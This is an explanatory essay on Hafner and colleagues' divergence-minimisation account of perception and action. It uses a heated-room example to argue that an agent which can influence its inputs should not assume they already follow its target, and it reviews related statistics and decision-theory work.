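# Why an agent should not treat future inputs as fixed when its own actions can influence them

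## Inputs, beliefs and targets: the background

Suppose a weather forecaster and a person with a heater each expect a temperature of 20 degrees, but the thermometer reads 14. The forecaster can only correct the forecast. The person with the heater can either correct the expectation or turn on the heater to make it come true. The same difference matters in designing learning systems, because many of them work by reducing the gap between what they predict and what they receive. A system that only observes can often assume that future data will agree with its model. If a system that can act makes the same assumption, it has no reason to act, because it has assumed there will be no gap for its actions to close.

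*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument as part of a general account of agents that perceive and act. The paper rewrites many existing objectives for learning and control as cases of a single objective, and contains no experiments.

### The terms

An input is anything the agent receives from its environment, such as a camera image, a thermometer reading or the label on a training picture. A latent variable is a quantity the agent does not observe and must infer, such as the true temperature behind a noisy thermometer reading or an unknown parameter of a model. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over latent variables. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. For example, "heat whenever the reading falls below 19" is a policy, while "heat from six until seven"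 is a plan fixed in advance. Hafner and colleagues write x for all the inputs together and z for everything else, including both the agent's actions and its latent variables.

The actual distribution gives the probabilities with which inputs, beliefs and actions really occur, given how the agent behaves. It covers both the agent and its surroundings, so in the heated room it depends on the policy for the heater as well as the weather and the insulation. It is the process that generates the data, together with the agent's responses to them, and not a model of the data. The agent may know parts of it poorly and can change only some of it. The symbol φ denotes everything an optimiser can change directly, such as the numbers that define a belief or a policy.

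The target distribution gives the probabilities the agent is built to match or bring about. The forecaster's target is a model of the weather. For the person with the heater, it is a preference that puts most of the probability on readings near 20. Hafner and colleagues use one distribution as both a model and a preference, so the agent draws inferences from the target and also acts to bring it about.

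Alemi and Fischer paired an actual distribution with a wanted one before Hafner and colleagues did. Their paper *TherML* (2018) studies how systems learn compact representations of data. They wrote that "World P is what we have" and described World Q as the world they wanted. They measured how far P fell short of Q and treated the terms outside their control as constants. Nothing in their set-up acts on the data. Hafner and colleagues extended the approach to inputs that an agent can influence.

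### KL divergence

To say how far the actual distribution lies from the target, one needs a measure. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an actual distribution p and a target t it is

KL[p || t] = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / t(x) ),

where the sum runs over all the values that x can take. Take a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.8. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), which comes to −0.235 + 0.458, or 0.223 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Somebody who recorded the tosses in a code designed for the model would spend 0.223 nats more per toss, on average, than somebody with a code designed for the real coin.

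The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The order of the distributions matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If a coin really lands heads 80% of the time and the model gives heads a probability of 50%, the divergence is 0.193 nats instead. Hafner and colleagues put the actual distribution first, so the average is over what really happens and can be estimated from samples of the running system alone.

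There are two ways to bring the 0.223 down to zero. One is to set the model's probability of heads to 0.5. The other is to leave the model alone and weight the coin so that it comes up heads eight times in ten. Because the formula gives zero in both cases, a single objective can cover both learning, which changes the model, and acting, which changes the coin.

### One objective for learning and for acting

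The objective that Hafner and colleagues propose is the joint divergence

KL[ actual(x, z) || target(x, z) ],

and the agent's task is to choose φ so as to make it small. What the two distributions contain depends on the problem.

In supervised learning, a system trains on examples that come with the right answers. The paper's example is a neural network that keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The inputs are images and their class labels, and the weights are the latent variable. The actual distribution is the data distribution multiplied by the current belief about the weights. The target is a prior (the distribution over weights before any data) multiplied by a likelihood (the probability of each label given the image and the weights). Because the images and labels are fixed, training can lower the divergence only by changing the belief.

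Reinforcement learning trains a policy by reward. Here x is the sequence of inputs, z is the sequence of actions, and the actual distribution describes the courses of events that the environment and the policy produce together. The target gives each course of events a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so one extra unit of reward multiplies that probability by about 2.7. Training changes the policy, and the inputs change with it. A common variant, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, also includes a copy of the environment's dynamics and a default distribution over actions in the target. The copy cancels against the real dynamics, which leaves a penalty for straying from the default actions, minus the expected reward.

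A target built from rewards may not sum to one the way probabilities should. Leaving out the normalizing constant shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, but a score of zero no longer means a perfect match.

Hafner and colleagues point out that the divergence can trivially describe any system that has settled down, if the target is the system's own actual distribution. The fact that an algorithm can be rewritten as divergence minimisation is therefore no evidence that the rewriting explains it. It is more informative to work out what follows from a particular target. The choice of KL is a further assumption, because an agent that cannot reach its target could settle somewhere else under another measure of divergence.

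### Variational free energy and the fixed dataset

When the data are fixed, the joint divergence reduces to a quantity that statisticians and neuroscientists already used, the variational free energy. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, defines it in just this way, as the joint divergence with the inputs held at their observed values. It splits into two parts:

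variational free energy = complexity − accuracy.

Complexity is the KL divergence of the belief from the prior, so it grows as the belief moves away from what the agent assumed before seeing the data. Accuracy is the average log probability of the data under the belief. A good belief explains the data without moving further from the prior than the data warrant.

Suppose a room is either warm or cold, and an agent starts with a probability of 0.9 that it is warm. A thermometer reads "warm" with probability 0.9 if the room is warm and 0.2 if it is cold. It now reads "cold". The agent could ignore the reading, become certain that the room is cold, or apply Bayes' rule. The scores below, in nats, show the trade-off.

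| Probability of "warm" after the reading | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (belief unchanged) | 0 | −2.095 | 2.095 |
| 0 (certain the room is cold) | 2.303 | −0.223 | 2.526 |
| 0.529 (Bayes' rule) | 0.448 | −1.324 | 1.772 |

A belief that ignores the reading has zero complexity but poor accuracy, while a belief held with certainty has high accuracy but also high complexity. Bayes' rule gives the belief with the lowest possible free energy. That minimum equals the surprisal of the input, which is its negative log probability under the agent's model. Before the reading, the model gave "cold" an overall probability of 0.17, so its surprisal is −ln 0.17, or 1.772. Free energy always equals the surprisal plus the KL divergence of the belief from the exact Bayesian answer, so it can never fall below the surprisal.

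The exact posterior takes one line of arithmetic to calculate when there are two possible states. In a large model, it requires a sum over every possible state of the world, which no computer can carry out. As Kenny explains, the usual solution is to restrict the belief to a manageable family of distributions and search for the one with the lowest free energy. This search requires only the prior, the likelihood and the belief itself.

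For a whole dataset, the joint divergence is the average free energy minus the entropy of the inputs. The entropy is the average surprisal of the inputs under the distribution that produced them, and it measures how varied they are. For tosses of a fair coin, it is 0.693 nats per toss whatever the agent believes. Subtracting 0.693 from the score of every candidate belief doesn't change which one scores lowest, so an optimiser can drop the term. This is routine in machine learning. For instance, *Latent Space Energy-Based Model of Symbol-Vector Coupling for Text Generation and Classification* (2021) writes the training of a text model as a KL divergence between two joint distributions and treats the entropy of the data as fixed.

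Hafner and colleagues allow the entropy of the inputs to be left out of the objective on the condition that the agent cannot influence those inputs. A heater can influence them. For example, one that runs in bursts makes the readings more variable than one that runs steadily. When the policy affects the inputs, their entropy depends on φ and belongs in the objective, unless the inputs contain no randomness or are equally noisy whatever the agent does.

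### Perception and action

In this framework, perception changes only the belief, while action changes the inputs. In the example of the cold reading, perception lowered the free energy from 2.095 to 1.772, the lowest any belief could reach for that reading. If the agent then uses a heater and the next reading is "warm", which the model gives a probability of 0.83, the lowest free energy a belief can reach falls to 0.186. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) makes the general point that minimising free energy by inference treats the surprisal as fixed, but an agent that chooses its actions can change the surprisal through the observations it selects.

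*The anticipating brain is not a scientist* illustrates the difference with a person whose body temperature is 39.8 degrees. If the body merely came to expect 39.8, the person would not live long. Going to the doctor might help, because it changes the temperature rather than the expectation.

Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, simulated an agent with a similar problem. The agent is on a surface where the temperature depends on position. It senses the local temperature and how fast that is changing, and it controls only its own velocity. It starts where the temperature is 20 and prefers 4. This preference is encoded as a false belief that temperatures in the environment drift towards 4 on their own. For the first 25 units of time, the agent cannot move. If it has far more confidence in its senses than in this belief, it estimates the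 local temperature correctly. If it has equal confidence in both, its estimate settles between the temperature it senses and the one it prefers. The free energy falls during this phase, then levels off. Once the agent can move, it travels to a place where the temperature is 4, and the free energy falls again as sensation, estimate and preference come to agree.

In both phases the agent follows the slope of the same quantity, with respect to its estimates in the first phase and its sensory readings in the second. The second phase also requires the agent to know how its movements change its readings, and Buckley and colleagues supplied that knowledge by hand. The simulation shows that one objective can drive both processes in a simple world, but not how an agent would learn the effects of its actions in a complicated one.

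Friston, Adams and Montague described the same division between perception and action in *What is value* (2012). The agent's internal states minimise the free energy of the inputs observed so far, and its actions select the next input that will, on average, have the lowest free energy. Active inference, the theory of behaviour that Friston and others built on this idea, usually scores actions with a separate quantity called expected free energy, but Kenny argues that a single divergence can serve for both perception and action. In robotics, *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial on a method called AICON, also adopts the principle that perception and action serve a common objective, but its agents follow the steepest immediate gradient instead of evaluating the expected consequences of their actions.

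*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) lists a third way to lower free energy, alongside perception and action. This is learning, which changes the model's parameters. Learning is usually good for a forecaster. If the room keeps turning out cold, a prior of 0.9 on "warm" was poor and should be revised. For the person with the heater, the same 0.9 expresses a wish, and an agent free to relearn it could lower its free energy by coming to expect a cold room instead of heating it. The joint divergence does not determine which parts of the target can be revised, so the designer has to decide.

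One response is to keep the two roles in separate factors. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, observe that Bayesian inference by itself does not include goals. They write the target as a model of the world multiplied by a "desire distribution" over inputs, which does not change with evidence about the world. They make the desire distribution uniform for inputs the agent has already observed, since desires about an unalterable past are of little use for control. The data distribution then puts all its probability on the values that occurred, and the joint objective becomes the variational free energy again.

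## When an observer may leave future inputs out

A weather forecaster has past readings and will receive more tomorrow, which the forecast cannot change. Hafner and colleagues list three common situations like this. In supervised learning, the test set is unavailable during training. In online learning, the training examples arrive over time. In filtering, an agent tracks a hidden state, such as a ship's position, using only the measurements it has received so far. In each case, the agent must form its belief from past inputs alone. But the joint divergence covers all inputs, so leaving out the future ones needs a justification.

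### Splitting the divergence into past and future

Hafner and colleagues build the restriction into the actual distribution. Reading the vertical bar as "given", it is

actual(past, future, z) = data(past, future) × belief(z | past).

The belief depends only on past inputs, because the agent cannot use what it has not received. The target is a model with three factors:

target(past, future, z) = prior(z) × likelihood(past | z) × prediction(future | z).

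Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the joint divergence splits into a past term and a future term:

KL[actual(past, z) || target(past, z)] + average of KL[data(future | past) || prediction(future | z)].

The past term is the average variational free energy of the past inputs minus their entropy, which does not depend on the agent's belief. The future term compares the real distribution of future inputs with the prediction under each value of the latent variable, then averages the result over the agent's belief.

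Hafner and colleagues remove the future term with what they call the Bayesian assumption. Bayesian reasoning works within a class of models and assumes that class is correct. If it is, future inputs follow the model's predictions and the future term is zero. The optimiser then reduces only the past term, which is ordinary variational inference.

### Zero, constant or merely uncontrolled

Even if an observer cannot control its inputs, the future term may not be zero, and it may vary with what the agent believes. Someone who says that an observer can disregard this term might mean either that it is zero or that it has the same value whatever the agent believes.

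Suppose an agent's model allows a coin only two biases, a probability of heads of 0.2 or 0.8. The agent started with equal belief in each and has seen two heads and two tails, so its belief is still split equally. The coin is actually fair. The agent's averaged prediction for the next toss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is correct. But the future term scores each bias separately and then averages the scores. The divergence of a fair coin from a bias of 0.8 is 0.223 nats, as before, and by symmetry it is the same for 0.2. If the tosses are independent of the latent variable, the future term is therefore 0.223 nats per toss.

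The table gives the future term for two beliefs and three assumptions about where the next toss comes from.

| Source of the next toss | Belief of 0.5 in the 0.8 bias | Belief of 0.9 in the 0.8 bias |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin, whatever the latent variable | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| A coin that lands heads 80% of the time, whatever the latent variable | 0.416 | 0.083 |
| The bias that the latent variable specifies | 0 | 0 |

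With the fair coin, the future term is constant but not zero, because both biases are equally wrong. With the coin that favours heads, the term changes with the observer's belief, even though the observer still cannot influence the tosses. This is because the term is the average surprisal of the future inputs under the individual biases, minus the entropy of those inputs. The observer cannot change the entropy, but the average surprisal depends on which biases the observer believes in.

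An agent that minimised the whole term for the second coin would shift its belief towards 0.8 without seeing any toss that supported that value. To do so, it would have to know the distribution of data it had not yet received. For an image classifier, the equivalent would be training on the test set.

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, gives the general inequality behind the fair-coin result. The average loss of the individual models is never lower than the loss of their averaged prediction. For the fair coin these losses are 0.916 and 0.693 nats, which differ by the same 0.223. Masegosa also proves that the belief with the lowest average loss gives the best averaged prediction only when no mixture of models does better than the best single model. For the fair coin, an equal mixture of the two biases does better than either one.

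Bayes' rule also does not preserve the equal mixture. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of a heads probability of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, those odds are about a million to one. Even while the belief is evenly split, the averaged prediction is right only for single tosses. The agent gives a probability of 0.68 that two successive tosses will match, when the real probability is 0.5.

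### Where the zero comes from

The last row of the table corresponds to the Bayesian assumption. The agent's model assumes that the coin has one of the two biases, which rules out a fair coin, and that the next toss will follow that bias. For each bias, the toss and the prediction then have the same distribution, so the future term is zero whatever the agent believes. This zero is calculated under the agent's model, and the divergence from the real coin can still be 0.223.

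In their equations, Hafner and colleagues treat the real future as independent of the latent variable once the past is known, but also assume that it follows a prediction that depends on the latent variable. Both can be true only if every value of the latent variable that the agent still considers possible gives the same prediction, for example because the agent's belief has settled on one value. Otherwise, the agent must treat future inputs as dependent on the latent variable.

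For an agent that tracks a hidden state, Kenny defines a future observation as having the distribution that the model assigns to it given the state. The divergence of the future observations given the states is therefore exactly zero, so the total is the free energy of the past observations plus a divergence between the agent's beliefs about future states and the model's forecast of them.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. To find the posterior from past inputs, we sum the model's probabilities over every possible future input. For a given coin bias, the probabilities of heads and tails sum to one, so the unseen toss multiplies each bias's score by one and does not change the posterior.

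With exact inference, a forecast cannot affect the estimate of the present, but with an approximation it can. This happens in Kenny's approximation, which treats the hidden states at different times as independent, because the update for the present state includes the agent's belief about the next one. Kenny describes two ways to run the updates. Filtering keeps the beliefs about earlier states fixed and revises those about the present and future. Smoothing also revises the beliefs about earlier states, and reaches a lower divergence.

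### Why the assumption suits an observer

If an observer's model includes everything the observer knows about the source of the data, the observer has no better description of future inputs. An agent that suspects the coin might be fair should include 0.5 among the possible biases in its model, rather than hold a separate opinion about future tosses.

The assumption also implies that imagined data cannot shift the belief on average. The agent with the evenly split belief would raise its belief in the 0.8 bias to 0.8 after a head and lower it to 0.2 after a tail. It considers the two results equally likely, so its average belief stays at 0.5.

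In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) base a method on this property. They attribute statistical uncertainty to missing observations, since anyone with the complete data would know the parameter. Their procedure draws the next observation from the current prediction, updates the prediction as if the observation were real, and repeats. The estimate after a long run is random. A theorem Doob published in 1949 implies that this estimate follows the ordinary Bayesian posterior when the predictions come from a Bayesian model.

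Fong and colleagues illustrated this with ten observations from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. With a standard normal prior, the posterior mean was 1.84 and the posterior variance was 1/11. They then extended the original data many times, each time with 1,000 simulated observations. The distribution of the final estimates was very close to the posterior from the ten real observations, so the simulations showed the remaining uncertainty but did not reduce it.

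In this method, the statistician can specify predictions directly instead of deriving them from a prior and a likelihood. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) does this for each one-step forecast, and *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) describes this freedom as a key advantage of the approach. The assumption about future inputs is then the statistician's explicit choice.

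An agent's confidence in its own model is weak evidence that the model is right. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the events it gives a probability of 30% will happen in the long run. The agent with the fair coin also expects its forecasts to be well calibrated. But after the 55 heads it gives the next toss an almost 0.8 probability of heads, when the real probability is still 0.5. Dawid considered his result destructive for the theory of coherence. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* revisits whether such forecasters can rationally be certain of their calibration.

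Hafner and colleagues name two practices in which it is wrong to assume that future inputs already follow the model, even though the learner only observes. In data augmentation, a designer adds altered examples, such as mirrored photographs, to the training data. In distillation, a designer trains one model on the outputs of another, often a larger one. In both, the designer draws the new data from a different distribution to improve the model. The designer knows something that the model does not yet contain, for instance that a mirrored cat is still a cat, and the assumption would leave that knowledge out.

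### The reason the inputs are missing

The Bayesian assumption concerns the values that future inputs will take. Whether the agent may also disregard the reason why it has not seen them is a separate matter, and statisticians studied it first for datasets with gaps. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which a Bayesian may ignore the process that causes the gaps:

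- The data are missing at random. Given the observed values, the gaps that occurred have the same probability whatever the missing values are.
- The parameters of the process that causes the gaps are distinct from the parameters of the data.

Ghahramani and Jordan (1994), in *Learning from incomplete data*, which Hafner and colleagues cite for the case of unobserved future inputs, show how the conditions work. If the data are missing at random, then

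P(observed values, gaps) = P(gaps | observed values) × P(observed values),

where only the last factor contains the parameters of the data. A Bayesian also needs a prior that treats the two sets of parameters as independent. Suppose that a weak battery makes a thermometer both less accurate and more likely to skip readings. The number of skipped readings then carries information about the accuracy of the others, and the agent should not ignore it.

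Future inputs usually meet the first condition, since they are missing only because they haven't arrived yet. A scientist who stops collecting data once the results look convincing also meets it, because the decision depends only on values already observed. The condition fails when the missing value itself affects whether it arrives.

The room in the earlier example is warm with a probability of 0.9. Suppose its thermometer sends readings over a radio link that loses half of them at random. If no reading arrives, the belief should stay at 0.9. If the link instead loses half of the "cold" readings but none of the "warm" ones, a missing reading must have been "cold", so the belief should fall to 0.529, just as it would if the reading had arrived. Ghahramani and Jordan give the similar example of a sensor that fails when its input exceeds some range, and conclude that the learner must then model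 the failures as well.

A simple method can give wrong answers even when data are missing at random. Ghahramani and Jordan generated pairs of correlated numbers and removed some of the second numbers according to the value of the first. The average of the remaining second numbers was too low. A maximum-likelihood estimate of the mean, which used the correlation, was higher than every remaining second number. For neural networks, they found that a missing training label is harmless because it drops out of the objective. When part of the network's input is missing, the learner needs a model of the inputs to average over the possible values.

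Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that Rubin's definition applies to the assumed model of why data are missing, which may differ from the true process. An agent's model can therefore satisfy the definition even if the agent is wrong about why its data are missing. Rubin called his conditions the weakest general ones under which ignoring the process always gives correct inferences. Seaman and colleagues add that these conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and consider it an open question whether substantially weaker ones would be enough for a Bayesian.

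A model's predictions can be wrong even when Rubin's conditions hold. Future tosses of the fair coin are missing for reasons unrelated to their values, so the agent may calculate its belief from past tosses alone, but its two-bias model is still wrong about the coin. The theory also assumes that the environment generates complete data and the learner sees only part of it. Tomorrow's weather fits that assumption, but the next temperature in a heated room does not, because it depends on how the agent uses the heater.

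## Why assuming the target removes the reason to act

The next reading in a heated room depends partly on the heater, so an agent that controls the heater cannot borrow the forecaster's assumption about future inputs. Hafner and colleagues give the reason in one sentence. An agent that can influence its future inputs should not assume that they already follow the target, "because there would be no need to intervene". Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

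1. An action is worth taking only if it lowers the divergence from the target by more than the action costs.
2. An agent that assumes its future inputs follow the target sets their divergence to zero under every policy.
3. Past inputs have already happened, so no policy can change what they contribute to the divergence.
4. Every policy therefore has the same divergence, and policies differ only in cost.
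5. No action that costs anything is worth taking.

The conclusion is absurd for an agent in a cold room with a working heater. Step 1 only restates the agent's task and step 3 is hard to deny, so we must reject the assumption in step 2. The problem is that it applies "under every policy". An agent may reasonably believe that its inputs will follow the target if it runs the heater, because that belief leaves open what happens if it doesn't.

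### The heater example

Suppose the target gives a "warm" reading a probability of 0.9 and a "cold" one 0.1. With the heater on, the next reading is "warm" with a probability of 0.8. With the heater off, the probability is 0.3. The divergences from the target, in nats, are

on: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

off: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.033.

Turning on the heater lowers the divergence by about 0.99 nats, so it is worth any cost below that. (In a target built from rewards, one nat corresponds to one unit of reward, which puts costs and divergences on the same scale.)

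If the agent assumes that the reading will follow the target, it predicts "warm" with a probability of 0.9 whether the heater is on or off. Both divergences are then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.9) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0, so the two policies tie, and even the smallest penalty for heating favours leaving the heater off.

The policies also tie under a more pessimistic assumption. If the agent takes the probability of "warm" to be 0.3 whatever it does, both policies have a divergence of 1.033. The agent can tell that the room will probably be cold, but it calculates that nothing it does would help. The table shows what happens under four assumptions when heating carries a penalty of 0.1 nats.

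| Assumed probability of "warm" | Divergence, heater on | Divergence, heater off | Choice | Real probability of "warm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 if on, 0.3 if off | 0.044 | 1.033 | On | 0.8 |
| 0.9 either way | 0 | 0 | Off | 0.3 |
| 0.8 either way | 0.044 | 0.044 | Off | 0.3 |
| 0.3 either way | 1.033 | 1.033 | Off | 0.3 |

An agent that assumes 0.9 will receive evidence against its forecast, because "warm" will come up three times in ten instead of nine, whereas an agent that assumes 0.3 will get the readings it predicted. The second agent's inaction makes its forecast accurate, and it sees no evidence that the heater would have helped. If the first agent responds by lowering its forecast to 0.3, but still doesn't let the forecast depend on the heater, it ends up in the same position as the second.

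Assuming the target also removes the reason to avoid harmful actions. Suppose the agent could open a window at no cost, which would reduce the probability of "warm" to 0.1 and raise the divergence to 1.758. An agent that assumes the target assigns every action a divergence of zero, including opening the window, so it has no more reason to keep the window shut than to turn on the heater.

An agent can also make this mistake for only part of the future. Suppose the heater takes an hour to have any effect. The agent predicts the first hour correctly for each policy, then assumes the target for every later hour. It therefore predicts a cold first hour and the target temperature afterward under every policy, so the policies tie again. To avoid this, the agent has to predict at least as far ahead as its actions have effects.

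### The formal version

Let φ stand for the policy. The part of the divergence that concerns future inputs is

F(φ) = KL[actual_φ(future | past) || target(future | past)].

Suppose the heater has a dial, where φ = 0 is off and φ = 1 is full power, and the probability of "warm" rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.8. The slope of F with respect to φ is then

0.5 × ln(actual odds of "warm" / target odds of "warm"),

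where the target odds are nine to one. The slope is −1.52 when the heater is off and −0.41 at full power. It is negative at every setting in between, so an optimiser that follows the slope downwards turns the dial all the way up.

Assuming that future inputs follow the target means replacing the actual distribution with the target:

F(φ) = KL[target(future | past) || target(future | past)] = 0.

Since φ no longer appears on the right, the slope is zero at every setting, and an optimiser stays wherever it started. The slope is also zero at a true minimum, where any move makes the result worse, but here the whole curve is flat, so a zero slope doesn't show which setting is best.

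If the future is fixed at some other distribution, such as 0.3 for "warm", F is a positive constant and its slope is again zero. The argument doesn't depend on KL divergence. If an agent calculates a score from the same forecast for every policy, every policy gets the same score, whether it is a divergence, an expected reward or the probability of reaching a goal.

The divergence is the average surprisal of the inputs under the target minus their entropy. It is 0.545 − 0.500 with the heater on and 1.643 − 0.611 with it off. The heater makes readings much less surprising under the target and slightly less varied. If the agent assumes its inputs will follow the target, both terms are 0.325 for every policy, so the divergence is always zero and gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another.

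An objective can also penalise actions for departing from default behaviour, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Hafner and colleagues suggest a version whose target leaves out the copy of the environment's dynamics. Suppose the default turns the heater on 30% of the time. The best policy weights each action by its default probability times e raised to minus its divergence. The weights are 0.3 × e^(−0.044) = 0.287 for "on" and 0.7 × e^(−1.033) = 0.249 for "off", so the agent should turn the heater on with a probability of 0.54. If it assumes the target, both divergences are zero, the weights remain 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent follows its default however cold the room is.

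### Predicting each policy separately

To fix this, the agent can predict the inputs separately for each policy, measure how far each prediction is from the target, add any penalties and choose the policy with the lowest total. The agent with the heater needs to predict what its actions will do and specify separately what it wants. In their treatment of control, Hafner and colleagues put "controlled dynamics", which depend on the policy, in the actual distribution and preferences in the target.

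They mention three ways to approximate the future inputs: planning with a learned model of the world, running the current policy and recording what happens, or replaying past inputs. They also require the agent to treat its own past actions as interventions. If the previous owner of the room used the heater only on the coldest nights, the records may show fewer "warm" readings with the heater on than with it off. The agent needs the probability of "warm" if it turns the heater on itself, which those records don't give directly.

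Decision theorists had faced the same choice between one forecast and several. *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (Spohn, 1977) compares the main mathematical models of rational choice. In the best-known model, by the statistician Leonard Savage, an agent has a single probability distribution over states of the world, and an act determines which consequence follows in each state. Savage doubted whether it was good, or even possible, to insist on a theory in which "acts are without influence on events". Peter Fishburn's alternative gives each act its own probability distribution over consequences. In the heater example, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 for "on", and 0.3 and 0.7 for "off". Spohn considered Fishburn's models the most natural and satisfactory, although deriving all their numbers from an agent's preferences seemed hopeless to him.

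Savage's model can still describe the heated room if its states specify how the room would respond to each act. For example, the states might be "warm either way" (probability 0.3), "warm only if the heater is on" (0.5), and "cold either way" (0.2). The agent cannot influence which state is true, so one distribution over them is enough. The state and the heater setting together determine the reading. Fishburn showed that such a translation is always possible. Spohn found it unnatural because it requires probabilities for combinations of statements like "if I did this, that would happen".

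The translation does show that an agent can hold some things fixed across its policies, such as the outdoor weather and the insulation of the walls, as the forecaster would. But it is a mistake to hold the indoor readings fixed too.

### Targets that come true and targets out of reach

When an agent controls its room well, the readings follow the target. Hafner and colleagues point out that the target predicts the system better as the agent brings the two closer together. Stopping the agent from using an accurate forecast may therefore seem perverse.

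But the forecast is accurate because of the policy, so the agent cannot use it to decide whether that policy is necessary. Suppose a better heater gives "warm" a probability of exactly 0.9. The divergence is 0 with this heater on and still 1.033 with it off. An agent that treats the 0.9 as fixed will conclude that heating is unnecessary and turn the heater off to save the cost, and the probability of "warm" will then fall to 0.3.

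An agent can even learn this mistaken assumption from its own success. If the heater has always been on, nine in ten of the recorded readings are "warm" and none come from an unheated room. A model trained on these readings, without the heater's setting as a variable, would predict a 0.9 probability of "warm" whether the heater was on or off. It would do well in any test on the old records but fail when the agent used it to decide whether to heat.

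Sometimes the target comes true without any action. If sunshine gives "warm" a probability of 0.9 while the heater is off, doing nothing has zero divergence from the target, and no policy can do better. But the agent can only discover this by predicting what will happen if it does nothing, and assuming the target skips that prediction.

An agent can have a reason to act even if it can't fully reach its target. The first step of the argument depends only on whether an action lowers the divergence by enough, not on whether it eliminates it. The original heater, for example, can't raise the probability of "warm" above 0.8, but it still removes about 96% of the divergence. Hafner and colleagues also allow for unreachable targets. They expect an agent in such an environment to settle into a "niche", a pattern of inputs that it can maintain despite disturbances.

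When no policy reaches the target, the choice among the better ones can depend on how the designer measures the remaining gap. Suppose a stronger heater gives "warm" a probability of 0.97. If the actual distribution is the first argument of the divergence, the stronger heater scores 0.037, slightly better than the ordinary heater's 0.044. The ranking reverses if the target comes first, with 0.053 for the stronger heater and 0.037 for the ordinary one. Both heaters are far better than no heating by either measure, but an agent that assumed the target would see no difference among the three options.

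If the heater is broken, the probability of "warm" is 0.3 whatever the agent does. The tie at 1.033 is then correct, and the agent is right not to make the effort. For this reading, the agent is in the same position as the forecaster.

### Can the agent predict its own choice?

Another objection is that the reading depends on the heater, which in turn depends on the agent. If the agent can predict its own choice, it can also predict the reading, so the future would seem to have a single distribution after all.

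Spohn used the close connection between these two predictions in his case against such self-knowledge. For the heater, it comes to

probability of turning it on = (overall probability of "warm" − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3).

An overall forecast of 0.55 for "warm" therefore implies a probability of 0.5 that the agent will turn the heater on. A forecast of 0.8 implies that it certainly will, and 0.3 that it certainly won't. The target's 0.9 would require a probability of 1.2, which is impossible, so an agent that knows what its heater can do is being incoherent as well as optimistic if it assumes the target.

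Spohn thought that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts. The model therefore could not give an unconditional probability to anything that depended on those acts, since doing so would treat the event as independent of them. He gave two arguments for this principle. First, to choose between acts, an agent needs to know what each would lead to and how much it would like the results, and a probability for the act itself adds nothing. Second, subjective probabilities are usually measured by betting, which doesn't work for the agent's own acts. Suppose somebody offers the agent a bet that it will turn on the heater. The agent can turn the heater on and collect, so only the net gain matters to it. A bet that costs 9 and pays 10 has the same net gain as one that costs 99 and pays 100, although the odds are very different, so the agent's willingness to bet reveals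 no probability.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose an agent prefers option A to option B. It would pay any price up to the full prize for a bet that it will choose A, because it can choose A and win. If betting rates measure probabilities, the agent must be certain that it will choose A. But Levi also held that a deliberating agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility. B would then not count as an option, and with only A left, the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi called an agent's probabilities for its own options a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation if the agent could not use them to calculate expected values, though he didn't claim that having them was incoherent.

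In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) objected to the betting argument that an agent with any doubt about whether it would go through with A should be wary of paying as much for a bet on A as the bet could win, since it could only break even or lose. Levi answered that the agent chooses "take the bet and do A" as a single option, so the doubt doesn't arise. Levi's argument therefore covers only agents that are sure they will carry out what they choose.

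Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejected the whole thesis, arguing that people usually have good evidence about what they will choose, including their past choices and present inclinations, and that this evidence is often better than what onlookers have. He also argued that bets are a poor measure of probability when they affect the outcome being bet on. He was highly confident that he would fall asleep each night, but he would have been much less confident if he had bet a million dollars on it. In reply to Levi's argument, he said that an agent may be certain it will choose rationally and still need to work out which choice is rational.

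Hájek also pointed out that the ban would extend beyond the agent's own acts. If he believed that his wife would worry if and only if he went on holiday to Iraq, he could not assign a probability to her worrying while he was deciding whether to go. Spohn had accepted this consequence for every event that depends on the agent's acts. In the heater example, the agent could not make any overall forecast of the temperature until it had decided what to do.

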